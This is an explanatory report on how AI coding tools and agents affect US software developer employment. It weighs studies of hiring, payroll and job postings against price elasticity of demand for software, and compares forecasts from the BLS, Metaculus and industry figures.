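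If both figures are right, developers gained 400,000 jobs while coders as a whole gained about 170,000, so the other coding occupations lost more than 200,000. Bessen notes that "computer programmer" jobs have been declining for decades. Some of the shift is probably employers renaming programmers as developers, which raises the developer count without hiring anyone. The 400,000 may also include some survey noise, since the growth in software output and in output per developer implies a much smaller rise.

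More recent official figures cover broader groups. CBINEWS's *美国就业市场整体下滑，但科技行业逆势增岗，软件开发岗最多* (2026), a Chinese trade article, reports an analysis of US government data by CompTIA, an industry association. In July 2026 employment in technology occupations fell by about 26,000, but the unemployment rate among technology workers also fell, from 2.9% to 2.8%, compared with 4.3% nationally. The low rate is less reassuring than it looks because government statisticians classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked as a developer does not count as an unemployed developer.

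The wider economy is weak too. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). If developer jobs fall this winter, it will be hard to separate the effect of AI from that of the general slowdown.

*The data does not show mass unemployment* (Lemire, 2026) reports that developers made up a larger share of the American population in 2025 than in 2021 and earned slightly more, about $148,000 on average. These figures rule out a collapse in developer employment, but they cannot show whether growth slowed after ChatGPT, because the hiring boom was still under way in 2021.

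### How Crane and Soto reach 500,000 missing jobs

A slowdown among coders could reflect a slowdown in the industries that employ them. Crane and Soto therefore estimated how many coders there would be if each industry's demand for them had grown at the same rate as the rest of its staff. Suppose half of all coders work in banks and half in software companies. If banks' other staff grow by 4% in a year and software companies' other staff do not grow at all, the number of coders should rise by 2%. If it falls by 1% instead, something has affected coders in particular and reduced their growth by 3 percentage points.

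Crane and Soto compared the actual and expected numbers of coders in every industry each month, using a government survey of households, and checked whether the gap grew faster after November 2022.

| Where coders work | Growth per year before ChatGPT | Growth per year after | Change, in points | Change after allowing for industry growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All industries | 4.9% | 1.0% | −3.9 | −3.2 |
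| Industries where more than a tenth of staff are coders | 6.1% | −0.1% | −6.2 | −3.6 |
| All other industries | 3.9% | 1.9% | −2.0 | −3.0 |

Slower industry growth explains only 0.7 of the 3.9 points. But in the industries that employ many coders, such as software publishing and contract programming, it explains about 2.6 of the 6.2 points.

Coder jobs are still growing outside the technology industries, as Levie would expect if software work is spreading to the rest of the economy. But growth there has halved, when a large increase in newly affordable projects should have raised it.

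Crane and Soto converted 3 points a year into a number of jobs by starting from 5.735 million coders in November 2022 and subtracting 3% a year for three years. That leaves about 5.23 million, or 500,000 fewer. This is a shortfall against what employment might have been, so it is compatible with the rise in the actual number of coders. Crane and Soto do not claim that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs. Many of the people affected would have found work in other occupations, and some may still write code as managers or analysts, whom the survey does not count as coders.

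The figure is also imprecise. The margin of error on the 3.2 points alone gives a range of roughly 330,000 to 740,000 jobs. When Crane and Soto halved or doubled the size of the group they called coders, most estimates stayed negative but many were no longer statistically significant. They also note that a rough calculation from earlier payroll research gives 475,000 missing jobs, but that figure covers workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations generally. Because the two totals cover different groups, their similarity does little to confirm either one.

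In most versions of the calculation, the same method found no significant change after November 2022 among the occupations least exposed to AI, which supports the estimate. The timing is less clear. The gap between coders and their industries widened noticeably only in mid-2024, which makes sense if employers needed time to learn what AI could do. But a statistical test for sudden changes in trend placed the change in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. Crane and Soto suspect that the test result mixes the effect of ChatGPT with that of the end of the pandemic.

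The method has a more serious limitation for the rebound question, because it takes each industry's growth as given. If AI made software cheaper and software companies grew as a result, the expected number of coders would rise with them, and the jobs that cheaper software created would not show up as a gain. Crane and Soto's test on bank tellers illustrates this. The number of tellers was roughly flat from 1980, but banking grew quickly, so the method finds a large negative shock to tellers even though cash machines may have helped banks expand.

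For coders, this bias is probably small so far. Employment in the industries that rely on them most grew 4.7% a year between February 2020 and October 2022 but has since shrunk 1% a year, so there has been little growth that AI could have caused.

### Companies that adopted Copilot

Crane and Soto compare coders before and after one date, so anything else that happened to coders around 2022 can distort the result. Raymond and Dillon compare companies instead. They studied 5,414 large GitHub customers, which together employ 38% of American programmers, and used the dates when each company reviews its GitHub contract.

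Large companies need approval from lawyers, security staff and purchasing staff to adopt new software. A contract review brings these people together anyway, so adding Copilot takes less effort then. The companies had set their review dates before the business version of Copilot went on sale in January 2023. A company with a review in February should therefore be similar to one with a review in November, except that it is likely to get Copilot sooner.

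A year after the review, companies were about 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than companies still awaiting review, and they were hiring 7.6% fewer technical workers a month. If reviews affect hiring only through Copilot, the whole 7.6% came from about a fifth of the companies, so the effect on each of them must be several times larger. The estimate from quarterly data is a 29% fall in technical hiring, with a margin of error from a 61% fall to a 9% rise, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

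Several checks suggest that Copilot was the cause. Contract reviews before 2023 had no effect on hiring, and reviews after 2023 did not change how many accountants the same companies hired. Companies also advertised 14% fewer technical jobs but took no longer to fill them, which suggests weaker demand for workers rather than a shortage of candidates.

Simpler comparisons would have been misleading, because companies that eventually adopted Copilot had hired unusually heavily in 2021. Compared with companies that never adopted it, their hiring fell by 10% after November 2022, which could be taken as evidence that AI destroys jobs, but their technical workforce was 7% larger, which could be taken as evidence that AI creates them.

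Raymond and Dillon found no increase in people leaving and no detectable change in the number of technical staff after a year. A year is too short to tell whether there was a full rebound. The average company had 823 technical workers and hired about 55 a quarter, so a 29% cut in hiring means about 16 fewer hires a quarter, or 64 a year. If people kept leaving at the usual rate, a full year of this would make the technical workforce about 8% smaller. But in the study, hiring began to fall only about five months after the review, so the workforce had little time to shrink.

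The companies were large and 47 years old on average, and smaller employers may have hired some of the people these companies did not. The data end in June 2025, before agents spread. At the time, Copilot mostly suggested code and answered questions, and assistants of that kind had almost no effect on finished software in Chen and Stratton's data. If companies cut hiring anyway, some managers were probably acting on what they expected AI to do. Raymond and Dillon acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of those expectations from the effect of AI itself.

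Chen and Stratton do cover agents, with data up to March 2026. They measured each firm's total staff from LinkedIn profiles and its engineers from activity on the Jellyfish platform, and found no significant change in either after firms adopted agents. The margin of error rules out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff, but only a fall of more than 13.8% in engineers. At the central estimate of the time agents save, developers' hours would fall by about 12% if orders for software did not grow. The margin for engineers allows a fall of that size, so the result is compatible with no rebound as well as with a complete one.

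### Beginners and experienced developers

At the companies Raymond and Dillon studied, Copilot cut the hiring of junior software engineers by about 40% a quarter, while the hiring of experienced software engineers did not change detectably. Junior hiring for jobs with less coding, such as systems engineering, was unaffected. The share of junior technical hires going into the four roles with the most coding fell from 72% before Copilot to 52% with it.

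Companies also became more demanding when hiring experienced engineers. New recruits had about 1.3 more years of experience and were 4.7 percentage points more likely to have a postgraduate degree. Companies favored experience even though earlier experiments had found that juniors gained the most speed from AI. Raymond and Dillon suggest that junior work consists largely of well-defined coding tasks, which a company can hand to a tool or to a senior engineer using one. Experienced engineers combine coding with design and responsibility for other people's work.

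*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports a similar split across the country, using records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% after November 2022 in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Older workers show no comparable gap.

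The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, as at Raymond and Dillon's companies. Separation rates fell at least as much for young workers in exposed occupations as for the rest.

The 19% covers all exposed occupations, including customer service, not just developers. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which draws on the same payrolls, tracks developers separately. Its July 2026 update shows that since ChatGPT's release, developer employment has fallen steeply among people aged 22 to 25, fallen modestly in the next age groups, and grown among older people. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) puts the fall among young developers at 20%, but its headline gives no starting date.

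Job postings for software developers have partly recovered, mostly for experienced people. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, US postings for software developers rose by almost 15% between late February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, and June 2026, while postings for all jobs fell by 7%. Developer postings had fallen to about 63% of their February 2020 level by February 2025 and have since risen to 72.5%.

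Senior roles account for 71% of the latest year's increase in postings, so postings below senior level also rose slightly overall. Indeed does not report what share of postings was senior to begin with, so the 71% figure alone doesn't show how far the mix has shifted.

Jobs with AI in the title make up 37% of the increase, and many of them are senior too. Some of these jobs involve building AI products, a new kind of demand that would exist even if AI had not made software cheaper to write. Postings also overstate hiring when employers advertise jobs they are in no hurry to fill, and research that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggests generative AI has made this more common.

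### Interest rates, over-hiring and tax

Technical hiring at the companies Raymond and Dillon studied began to fall in March 2022, ten months before they could buy Copilot. The US Federal Reserve started raising interest rates that month, which made growth more expensive for technology companies to finance. Even companies that never adopted Copilot cut their monthly hiring from 2.7% of staff to 1.8% between January 2022 and December 2024.

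Raymond and Dillon estimated how much of the overall fall in technical hiring between 2022 and 2024 came from Copilot. The estimate is 19% if only companies that adopted it because of a contract review reacted to it, and 51% if every adopter reacted as strongly. A more cautious calculation, which applies the 7.6% effect of the review itself, gives 10%. On these estimates, about half or more of the fall had other causes.

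Pandemic over-hiring is one possible explanation for the slowdown. Employment at software publishers grew by more than 10% a year between February 2020 and October 2022 and then stopped growing. Crane and Soto find that the number of jobs in coder-heavy industries is now about where it would be if pre-pandemic growth had continued, which looks more like a return to normal than a collapse. Over-hiring does not explain why employment of coders fell behind that of other workers in the same industries.

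A 2022 tax change also required American companies to deduct research and development costs, including developers' pay, over five years instead of all in the first year. Economists disagree about whether this reduced spending. Crane and Soto found much the same slowdown in industries that do little software development, where the rule should matter less. The gap for young workers barely changed when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out all computer occupations, so the tax change is unlikely to be its main cause.

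Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested other explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations. The table compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth, between November 2022 and June 2026.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, in points |
|---|---|
| None | −18 |
| How sensitive the occupation is to interest rates | −18 |
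| How much of the work people do from home | −15 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9 |
| All three | −8 |

Adjusting for interest rates doesn't change the gap, which also kept widening after rates peaked. However, the measure of sensitivity to rates dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods. Adjusting for education halves the gap. AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case this adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Or something else may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. After all three adjustments, the remaining gap of 8 points is not statistically significant.

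Part of the gap also reflects the end of the boom. Young workers in exposed occupations pulled ahead by about 13 points by mid-2020 and have since lost 30. About 13 points of that loss only reversed the earlier gain, leaving them about 17 points behind where they started.

The strongest reason for caution is that the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points in the ADP payrolls but only 2 points in a large government survey, and the survey's margin of error includes zero. ADP's sample leans towards large companies, and the researchers kept only firms that stayed in it throughout, which excludes start-ups. Young developers may have done better at small or new companies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

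### Layoffs blamed on AI

Many companies that cut jobs in 2026 cited AI, but the details often suggest other causes. The Normal Tech essay describes three cases. Block, a payments company, announced 4,000 job cuts in February, and its founder Jack Dorsey said AI had made smaller teams possible. But Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Snap cut about 1,000 jobs in April and also cited AI, but an activist investor had just demanded savings. When Intuit cut 3,000 jobs in May, it was journalists who linked the cuts to AI, and the chief executive denied the link.

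In one survey, 59% of American hiring managers said they emphasise AI when they explain layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds better than financial trouble. Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies that announce mass layoffs to tick a box if AI was a cause. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, and none ticked it. By late May 2026, one company had ticked it, for 46 of about 25,000 workers.

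A company has little to gain from ticking the box, so the true number is probably higher. Raymond and Dillon, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues, both find the effect in hiring. Even a correct figure would therefore miss most of it, because a company doesn't file a notice when it stops recruiting graduates.

Some employers have cut staff because of what they expect AI to do later. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives around the world, 21% said their organisation had made large staff reductions in anticipation of AI, and only 2% had made them because of AI already in use. Normal Tech takes this as a sign that executives have fallen for exaggerated stories.

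Job cuts of this kind matter for the rebound question whether or not the executives are right. When a company cuts staff before a tool saves any time, it produces less software, or the remaining staff work harder. Without an efficiency gain, there is no rebound in demand. Employment can then fall by more than any elasticity calculation predicts, at least until companies find they need the people after all.

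### What employment implies about rebound

There were more coders in early 2026 than in late 2022, so growth in demand, from whatever source, has roughly covered the hours that AI saved. How employment compares with what it would have been without AI is less certain, and the 500,000 missing jobs, about 9% of coders, are a poor measure of the difference. For time savings to explain the whole shortfall, AI would have had to cut coders' hours nationwide by at least 9% by early 2026, and by more if cheaper software had brought new orders.

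The shortfall is larger than the measured productivity gains can explain. Agents saved about 12% of developers' hours at the firms that adopted them, but many firms had not yet done so, and earlier assistants saved almost nothing. Part of the shortfall must therefore come from companies holding back hiring in expectation of AI, from coders moving into jobs with other titles, or from causes unrelated to AI.

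The job totals also don't show how strongly buyers respond to price, because the same totals are consistent with a weak or a strong response. Suppose there are 100 developers, AI cuts the hours each piece of software takes by 5%, and three years later there are 103 developers. Orders for software must have grown by about 8.4%. If they would have grown by 8% without AI, there would have been 108 developers, and the rebound is only about 7%. If they would have grown by 3% without AI, there would have been 103 developers anyway, and the rebound is 100%. Raymond and Dillon's method removes much of this problem for hiring, but they could not observe how much software the companies produced, so their results don't yield an elasticity either.

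The evidence is clearer for junior engineers. Within a company, extra orders should raise demand for junior and senior engineers alike, so the difference in their employment must come from how AI changes the work. If extra orders raised hiring equally in every role, a company that had cut junior engineering hires by 40% would need about two-thirds more work to restore them. Agents save about 12% of developers' hours but make software only about 5% cheaper once other costs and AI fees are counted. Even at a price elasticity of demand of 2, that price cut would bring only about 10% more orders, far less than the two-thirds needed.

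## What should a forecast of developer jobs assume?

Forecasts for the next five to ten years range from 10% more American software developers to the end of software engineering as an occupation. Most forecasters agree that AI will cut the developer hours a given piece of software takes. They disagree about how far the hours will fall and how much more software people will order, and few put a number on either. But anyone can work out the numbers a forecast implies and compare them with the evidence.

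### The official projection

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment of software developers to grow 10%, from 1,717,800 in 2025 to 1,892,600 in 2035 (*Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*). The projected growth for all occupations is 3.5% (*Employment Projections*, 2026). The bureau counts computer programmers separately, and its tables show 7% fewer of them by 2035.

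The Bureau of Labor Statistics produces these figures by extending past trends and assuming that productivity and technology will advance about as fast as they have before, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*. It does not call them a forecast. It adjusts for a new technology only when it has convincing evidence, and it does not try to predict recessions.

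The Bureau of Labor Statistics has treated AI mainly as a source of demand for developers. In *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025) wrote that AI suits developers' tasks well, but that higher productivity "may lower prices and increase demand for software products". They thought employment was unlikely to fall because they saw no clear evidence that productivity would grow faster than demand. They gave no elasticity. The bureau's list of adjustments for 2024 to 2034 gives only reasons for growth in developer jobs, such as internet-connected devices and research on AI and robotics, but it adjusts programmer jobs downward because of automation. This difference is hard to defend because coding agents now do the work of both occupations.

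The projected 10% increase in developers over ten years is about 1% a year. If output per developer keeps growing by 4.3% a year, as in Bessen's data, software output has to grow by about 5.3% a year for the projection to hold. That is a cautious assumption, since output grew by 9.3% a year over the past two decades. If AI also doubles output per developer over the decade, on top of that trend, output has to grow by nearly 13% a year, which is a bold assumption.

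The bureau's projected growth in developer jobs has also shrunk in each of the last two rounds. Machovec and colleagues reported a projected rise of 17.9% between 2023 and 2033, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported 15.8% for 2024 to 2034. The bureau now projects about 100,000 fewer jobs for 2035 than it once projected for 2033. Slow actual growth helps explain the revisions, since the bureau's count of developers rose by only 1.5% between 2023 and 2025.

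Two older cases show how the bureau's caution can hurt or help its projections. When digital cameras arrived, its economists projected that jobs for photographic process workers would fall by 23.6% between 2004 and 2014. The jobs fell by 67%. In the 2010s the economists declined to adjust their projections for self-driving trucks, and the number of heavy-truck drivers grew from about 1.7 million in 2012 to more than 2.2 million in 2023. Machovec and colleagues chose both examples, so they don't show how accurate the bureau is overall. But the photo-processing case shows that a projection can get the direction right and still miss most of a fast decline.

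### Forecasts that count tasks

Many predictions of job losses start from exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. If AI can do half of a developer's tasks, a forecaster might conclude that half of developers will lose their jobs. That follows only if companies produce the same amount of software as before, however cheap it becomes. Forecasters who reason this way are assuming a rebound of zero, usually without saying so.

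The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its own exposure ratings in August 2026 and warned in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) that a rating is neither a productivity forecast nor an estimate of how many workers AI will replace. The ratings do not separate tasks that AI takes over from tasks that it helps with. Some of the underlying scores describe AI as it was in mid-2023 or earlier, so they understate what today's agents can do. They also treat each task as independent, so they miss bottlenecks such as slow code review and may overstate the hours saved. The bureau's staff used exposure scores only to choose which occupations to study, according to its *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment*.

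Fofanah's simulation shows how much a forecast can depend on whether firms can add positions. AI raised unemployment by 23.7 percentage points when he fixed the number of positions, but by 4.1 points, about a sixth as much, when firms could add them with an elasticity of 2. He did not fit the model to programmers, so the ratio should not be applied to them, but the comparison shows the effect of added positions, which an exposure forecast leaves out.

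### Forecasts of heavy losses

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made some of the best-known predictions of heavy job losses, but news outlets differ on how strong those predictions are. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (2026), he warned that AI could replace some entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Wipe Out 50% of White-Collar Jobs* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports that AI could disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years. The headline leaves out "entry-level", and disrupting a job is not the same as eliminating it. Amodei expects coding to go first and software engineering after it, according to *Coding Going Away First, Then Software Engineering* (2026), a report by the Indian news outlet Madhyamam.

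Suppose someone takes the 50% as a forecast for developers. In the example where software costs 100, of which 60 is developer pay, the number of jobs halves only if AI removes a large enough share of the hours in each piece of software. That share depends on the price elasticity:

- 50% of the hours if buyers order nothing extra
- 58% at an elasticity of 0.5
- 68% at an elasticity of 1
- 86% at an elasticity of 2

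Companies that use agents have saved about 12% so far, so a low elasticity alone would not be enough to eliminate half of all developer jobs within five years. A loss that large would depend mostly on AI improving very quickly. If AI ends up doing all of software engineering, the elasticity will no longer matter.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July that he saw no significant impact of AI on the American labour market. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, presents this as refuting Amodei. But McCrory was describing the present and Amodei was predicting the next few years, so they could both be right.

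Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, expect smaller losses across the economy. *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* reports that they expected the American occupations most exposed to AI to shrink by 17.2% by 2035 and the least exposed to grow by 4.6%. Metaculus' question on software developers, *What will the percent change in people employed as software developers*, has 57 forecasters. The factors they weigh include more projects because software is cheaper, quick adoption of AI, and high wages that make developers tempting to lay off. The question page gives the direction of each factor's effect but not its size, so readers cannot tell how large a rebound the forecasters expect.

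### Forecasts of growth

Rob Collie runs P3 Adaptive, a 50-person data consultancy that hired its first software developer in January 2026 and another in April. A developer who could handle only one project at a time had never been worth the salary, but Collie believes AI now lets one developer do the work of three. In *Big Tech is laying off developers. My company just hired its first*, Collie (2026) expects many small firms and company departments to reach the same conclusion, and thinks total developer employment may well pass its old peak.

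Collie says the only claim in his essay he is sure of is that the world makes more of something when it becomes cheaper. That is true at any elasticity above zero, but developers need a much higher one to keep their jobs. If AI triples what a developer produces and software that cost 100 now costs 65 including AI fees, orders have to triple to keep the same number employed. That takes an elasticity above 2.5, while the evidence on software demand suggests 0.5 to 2. At an elasticity of 1, orders would also have to grow by about 7% a year for ten years for reasons unrelated to price.

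His tripling is also far above the gains researchers have found in finished software. If the true gain is smaller, fewer firms like his will be able to afford a first developer, though big software companies will also have less reason to cut developers. The two hires do show latent demand in at least one small firm, which sells data and AI services.

Collie's historical comparison is Power BI, a Microsoft tool he helped build, which let people without technical training analyse company data. He says the specialists it threatened became busier and the profession grew from thousands to millions. He gives no source for these numbers, and many of the millions were presumably office workers doing analysis for the first time. The equivalent for developers would be at least as close to Schmidt's restaurant owners building their own programs as to a hiring boom.

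Levie and Slok also expect lower costs to create more jobs than they remove, which implies a rebound above 100%. They name projects that would become affordable, but nobody has measured how many there are. Narayanan and Kapoor's cautious optimism in their Normal Tech essay requires a weaker assumption. They expect people to keep deciding and delivering, so AI would remove fewer hours of work and new orders would have fewer to replace.

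### What other growth in demand does

The table starts with 100 developers and uses the earlier example, in which AI halves the developer hours in each piece of software and the cost falls from 100 to 75. The third column adds five years of 5% annual growth in orders for reasons unrelated to price, such as new devices or rising incomes.

| Price elasticity | Developers, no other growth | Developers, after five years of 5% growth | Years of 5% growth needed to return to 100 |
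|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58 | 74 | 11 |
| 1 | 67 | 85 | 8 |
| 2 | 89 | 113 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 119 | 151 | none |

Five years of 5% annual growth multiplies the number of developers by 1.28, which is about the same effect as raising the elasticity from 1 to 2 (1.33). The growth also lowers the break-even elasticity from 2.4 to 1.6.

Economists are about as unsure of demand growth at constant prices as they are of the elasticity. American output data are consistent with anything from no growth to 8% a year. Over five years, 8% annual growth would give 47% more developers than no growth, and an elasticity of 2 would give 54% more than an elasticity of 0.5. A forecaster who justifies the elasticity but not the growth rate leaves out about half of the uncertainty.

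Growth in demand can hide displacement without undoing it. Without AI, employment would have grown from 100 to 128 over the same five years. With AI and an elasticity of 2, it reaches 113, which is still growth but 11% below what it would have been. The bureau expects more developers mostly because of demand that doesn't depend on software becoming cheaper, such as demand from connected devices, electric vehicles, robotics and worries about computer security.

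Output per developer was already growing by about 4% a year before AI tools. If that continues, it cancels most of the 5% growth unless the resulting lower prices lead buyers to buy more software. A forecaster should say whether a growth rate already accounts for ordinary productivity gains.

Growth restores the jobs much sooner if companies save only as much as they have so far. At an elasticity of 1, those savings reduce 100 developers to 92, and growth of 5% a year brings the number back to 100 in about 20 months. This is one reason total employment can keep rising while companies that adopt the tools hire less.

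### Losing jobs quickly and gaining them slowly

An employer can leave a vacancy unfilled as soon as a tool saves time. A new project takes longer to start, because somebody has to notice that it has become affordable, find a budget and agree on what to build. If the elasticity is 0.5 in the first year and rises to 2 after several years, the number of developers in the example falls from 100 to 58 before recovering to 89.

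Fofanah's simulation follows this pattern. Unemployment was 8.3 points higher in the period when AI arrived and 9.1 points higher in the next. The gap narrowed to 2.9 points by the middle of the run, as firms expanded and workers who had been dismissed found jobs, and ended at 4.5. Collie expects a similar dip in employment. He thinks that for the next few quarters large companies will cut staff faster than new buyers appear, because boards understand savings more easily than projects that take years.

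Metaculus forecasters expect the reverse for the economy as a whole. Their median forecasts in the *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* are that total American employment will rise 1% by 2027, then fall 0.5% by 2030 and 4% by 2035. One forecaster explains that AI's limits and slow adoption will delay the effect, although heavy users could force competitors to adjust sooner. The path of employment therefore depends on how quickly companies adopt AI and how quickly buyers respond. Employment may never dip if adoption is slow and buyers respond quickly, but in the opposite case it dips and partly recovers.

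Past cases do not show whether developer jobs would do better in the short run or the long run. The rebound in driving grows over time, but jobs in cotton, steel, cars and banking held up for years and then fell. A forecast of the effect of AI on developer jobs that gives no date could be right for one period and wrong for another.

### A technology that keeps improving

Most rebound estimates describe a single improvement followed by time to adjust, which buyers of software may never get. Suppose AI halves developer hours gradually over five years, the elasticity of demand is 2, and orders depend on the price three years earlier because projects take that long to plan and fund. At the end of the fifth year there are 65 developers. If progress stopped then, the number would rise to 89 over the next three years. If another AI model cuts the hours again, the recovery may never be visible.

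Each further productivity gain is also harder to offset, because other costs and AI fees limit how far the price can fall. If the elasticity is 2, the first halving of hours leaves 89 of every 100 developers, the second leaves 69 and the third leaves 45.

A forecaster therefore has to assume how fast developer hours per unit of software will fall, and should check that assumption against finished software. Coding benchmark scores are a poor substitute because most of the extra code does not yet become finished work. If agents start reviewing each other's code reliably, that could change quickly, and a forecast that projected today's gains forward would be out of date within months.

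### What to track

Some readings would push a forecast up or down before employment totals do.

| Indicator | Latest reading | Suggests developers keep their jobs | Suggests they lose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished software per developer | About 14% higher at firms using agents | Gains stay near this level | Gains of 50% or more within a few years |
| Prices of comparable software projects | Almost no data | Quotes fall as fast as costs, and orders rise by a larger percentage | Quotes fall and orders barely rise |
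| Growth of software output against output per developer | 8.3% against 6.0% a year, 2022 to 2025 | Output keeps growing faster | Output per developer grows faster |
| Companies' spending on AI against developer pay | No good national figure | Both rise | AI spending rises while total developer pay falls |
| Hiring of junior engineers | About 40% lower per quarter after firms adopted Copilot | Recovers at firms that use agents | Stays low, and senior hiring falls too |
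| Software made without developers | About a million non-developers use Codex each week | It meets needs that nobody paid for | Customers cancel subscriptions and contracts |

Several of these mislead when read alone. More finished software per developer reduces employment if orders are flat, but not if orders grow as fast. If prices stay the same while costs fall, suppliers are keeping the savings, and forecasters learn nothing about how buyers would respond to lower prices. Forecasters can test the elasticity of demand only when prices fall, and even then they have to allow for orders that would have come anyway.

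The comparison in the third row shows how close growth in output is to growth in output per developer, though it doesn't explain why employment grows. If annual growth in output per developer rose by another three percentage points and output growth did not rise, employment would start to fall.

A forecast should compare AI spending with developer pay within the same companies. If a company's software budget is fixed, every extra dollar for AI must come from spending on developers, other staff or other suppliers.

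A forecast of junior hiring needs the decline's starting date as much as its size. Tech Times UK, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, reports a fall of nearly 20% among developers aged 22 to 25 since 2024. Collie, also citing Stanford research, reports a 20% fall since late 2022. A 20% fall is much faster over two years than over more than three, so anyone projecting it forward should check the original data.

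### How to state the result

A forecast should state which workers it counts. The bureau counts 1.7 million software developers, Bessen 2.5 million, and Crane and Soto 5.7 million coders, so the same forecast can be right for one group and wrong for another. Adding the bureau's computer programmers to its developers helps keep renamed jobs from distorting the forecast, and it lowers projected growth to 2035 from 10% to 9%. Asterisk's *AI Isn’t Coming for Tech Jobs—Yet* gives an earlier example of a testable question, which was how much employment in computer and mathematical occupations would change between 2023 and 2025 by the bureau's count. That question is less useful here because the group includes many people who do not write software.

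The forecast should then give a range for each set of conditions. An illustration for the bureau's software developer category in 2030, a year for which the bureau publishes no projection, assumes an elasticity between 0.5 and 2. It also assumes that orders grow by 0% to 3% a year for reasons unrelated to price, after ordinary productivity gains, that buyers get the whole saving, and that developers do all the extra work.

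| AI's effect on developer hours per unit by 2030 | Developers in 2030 |
|---|---|
| 12% fewer, and software 5% cheaper | 1.54 million to 1.93 million |
| Half as many, and software 25% cheaper | 0.99 million to 1.77 million |

In the second case, the top of the range drops to about 1.4 million if AI agents or non-programmers do half of the work that lower prices create. Each condition could be wrong independently of the others, and a reader who disagrees with one can change it and recalculate.

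The forecaster can attach a probability to each case and revise it as the indicators change. It also helps to separate a forecaster's own uncertainty from disagreement among forecasters, who can all be very unsure and still agree with one another. Metaculus' *Forecast Statistics Dashboard* measures uncertainty by the width of the middle half of the combined forecast, and disagreement by how far the average forecaster is from that combined forecast.

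The two ranges in the table overlap, so a bureau count of 1.6 million developers in 2030 would fit either a modest drop in hours per piece of software with weak demand or a halving of those hours with strong demand. To tell which forecast was right, the forecaster would need to know how many hours each piece took and how many pieces people ordered.
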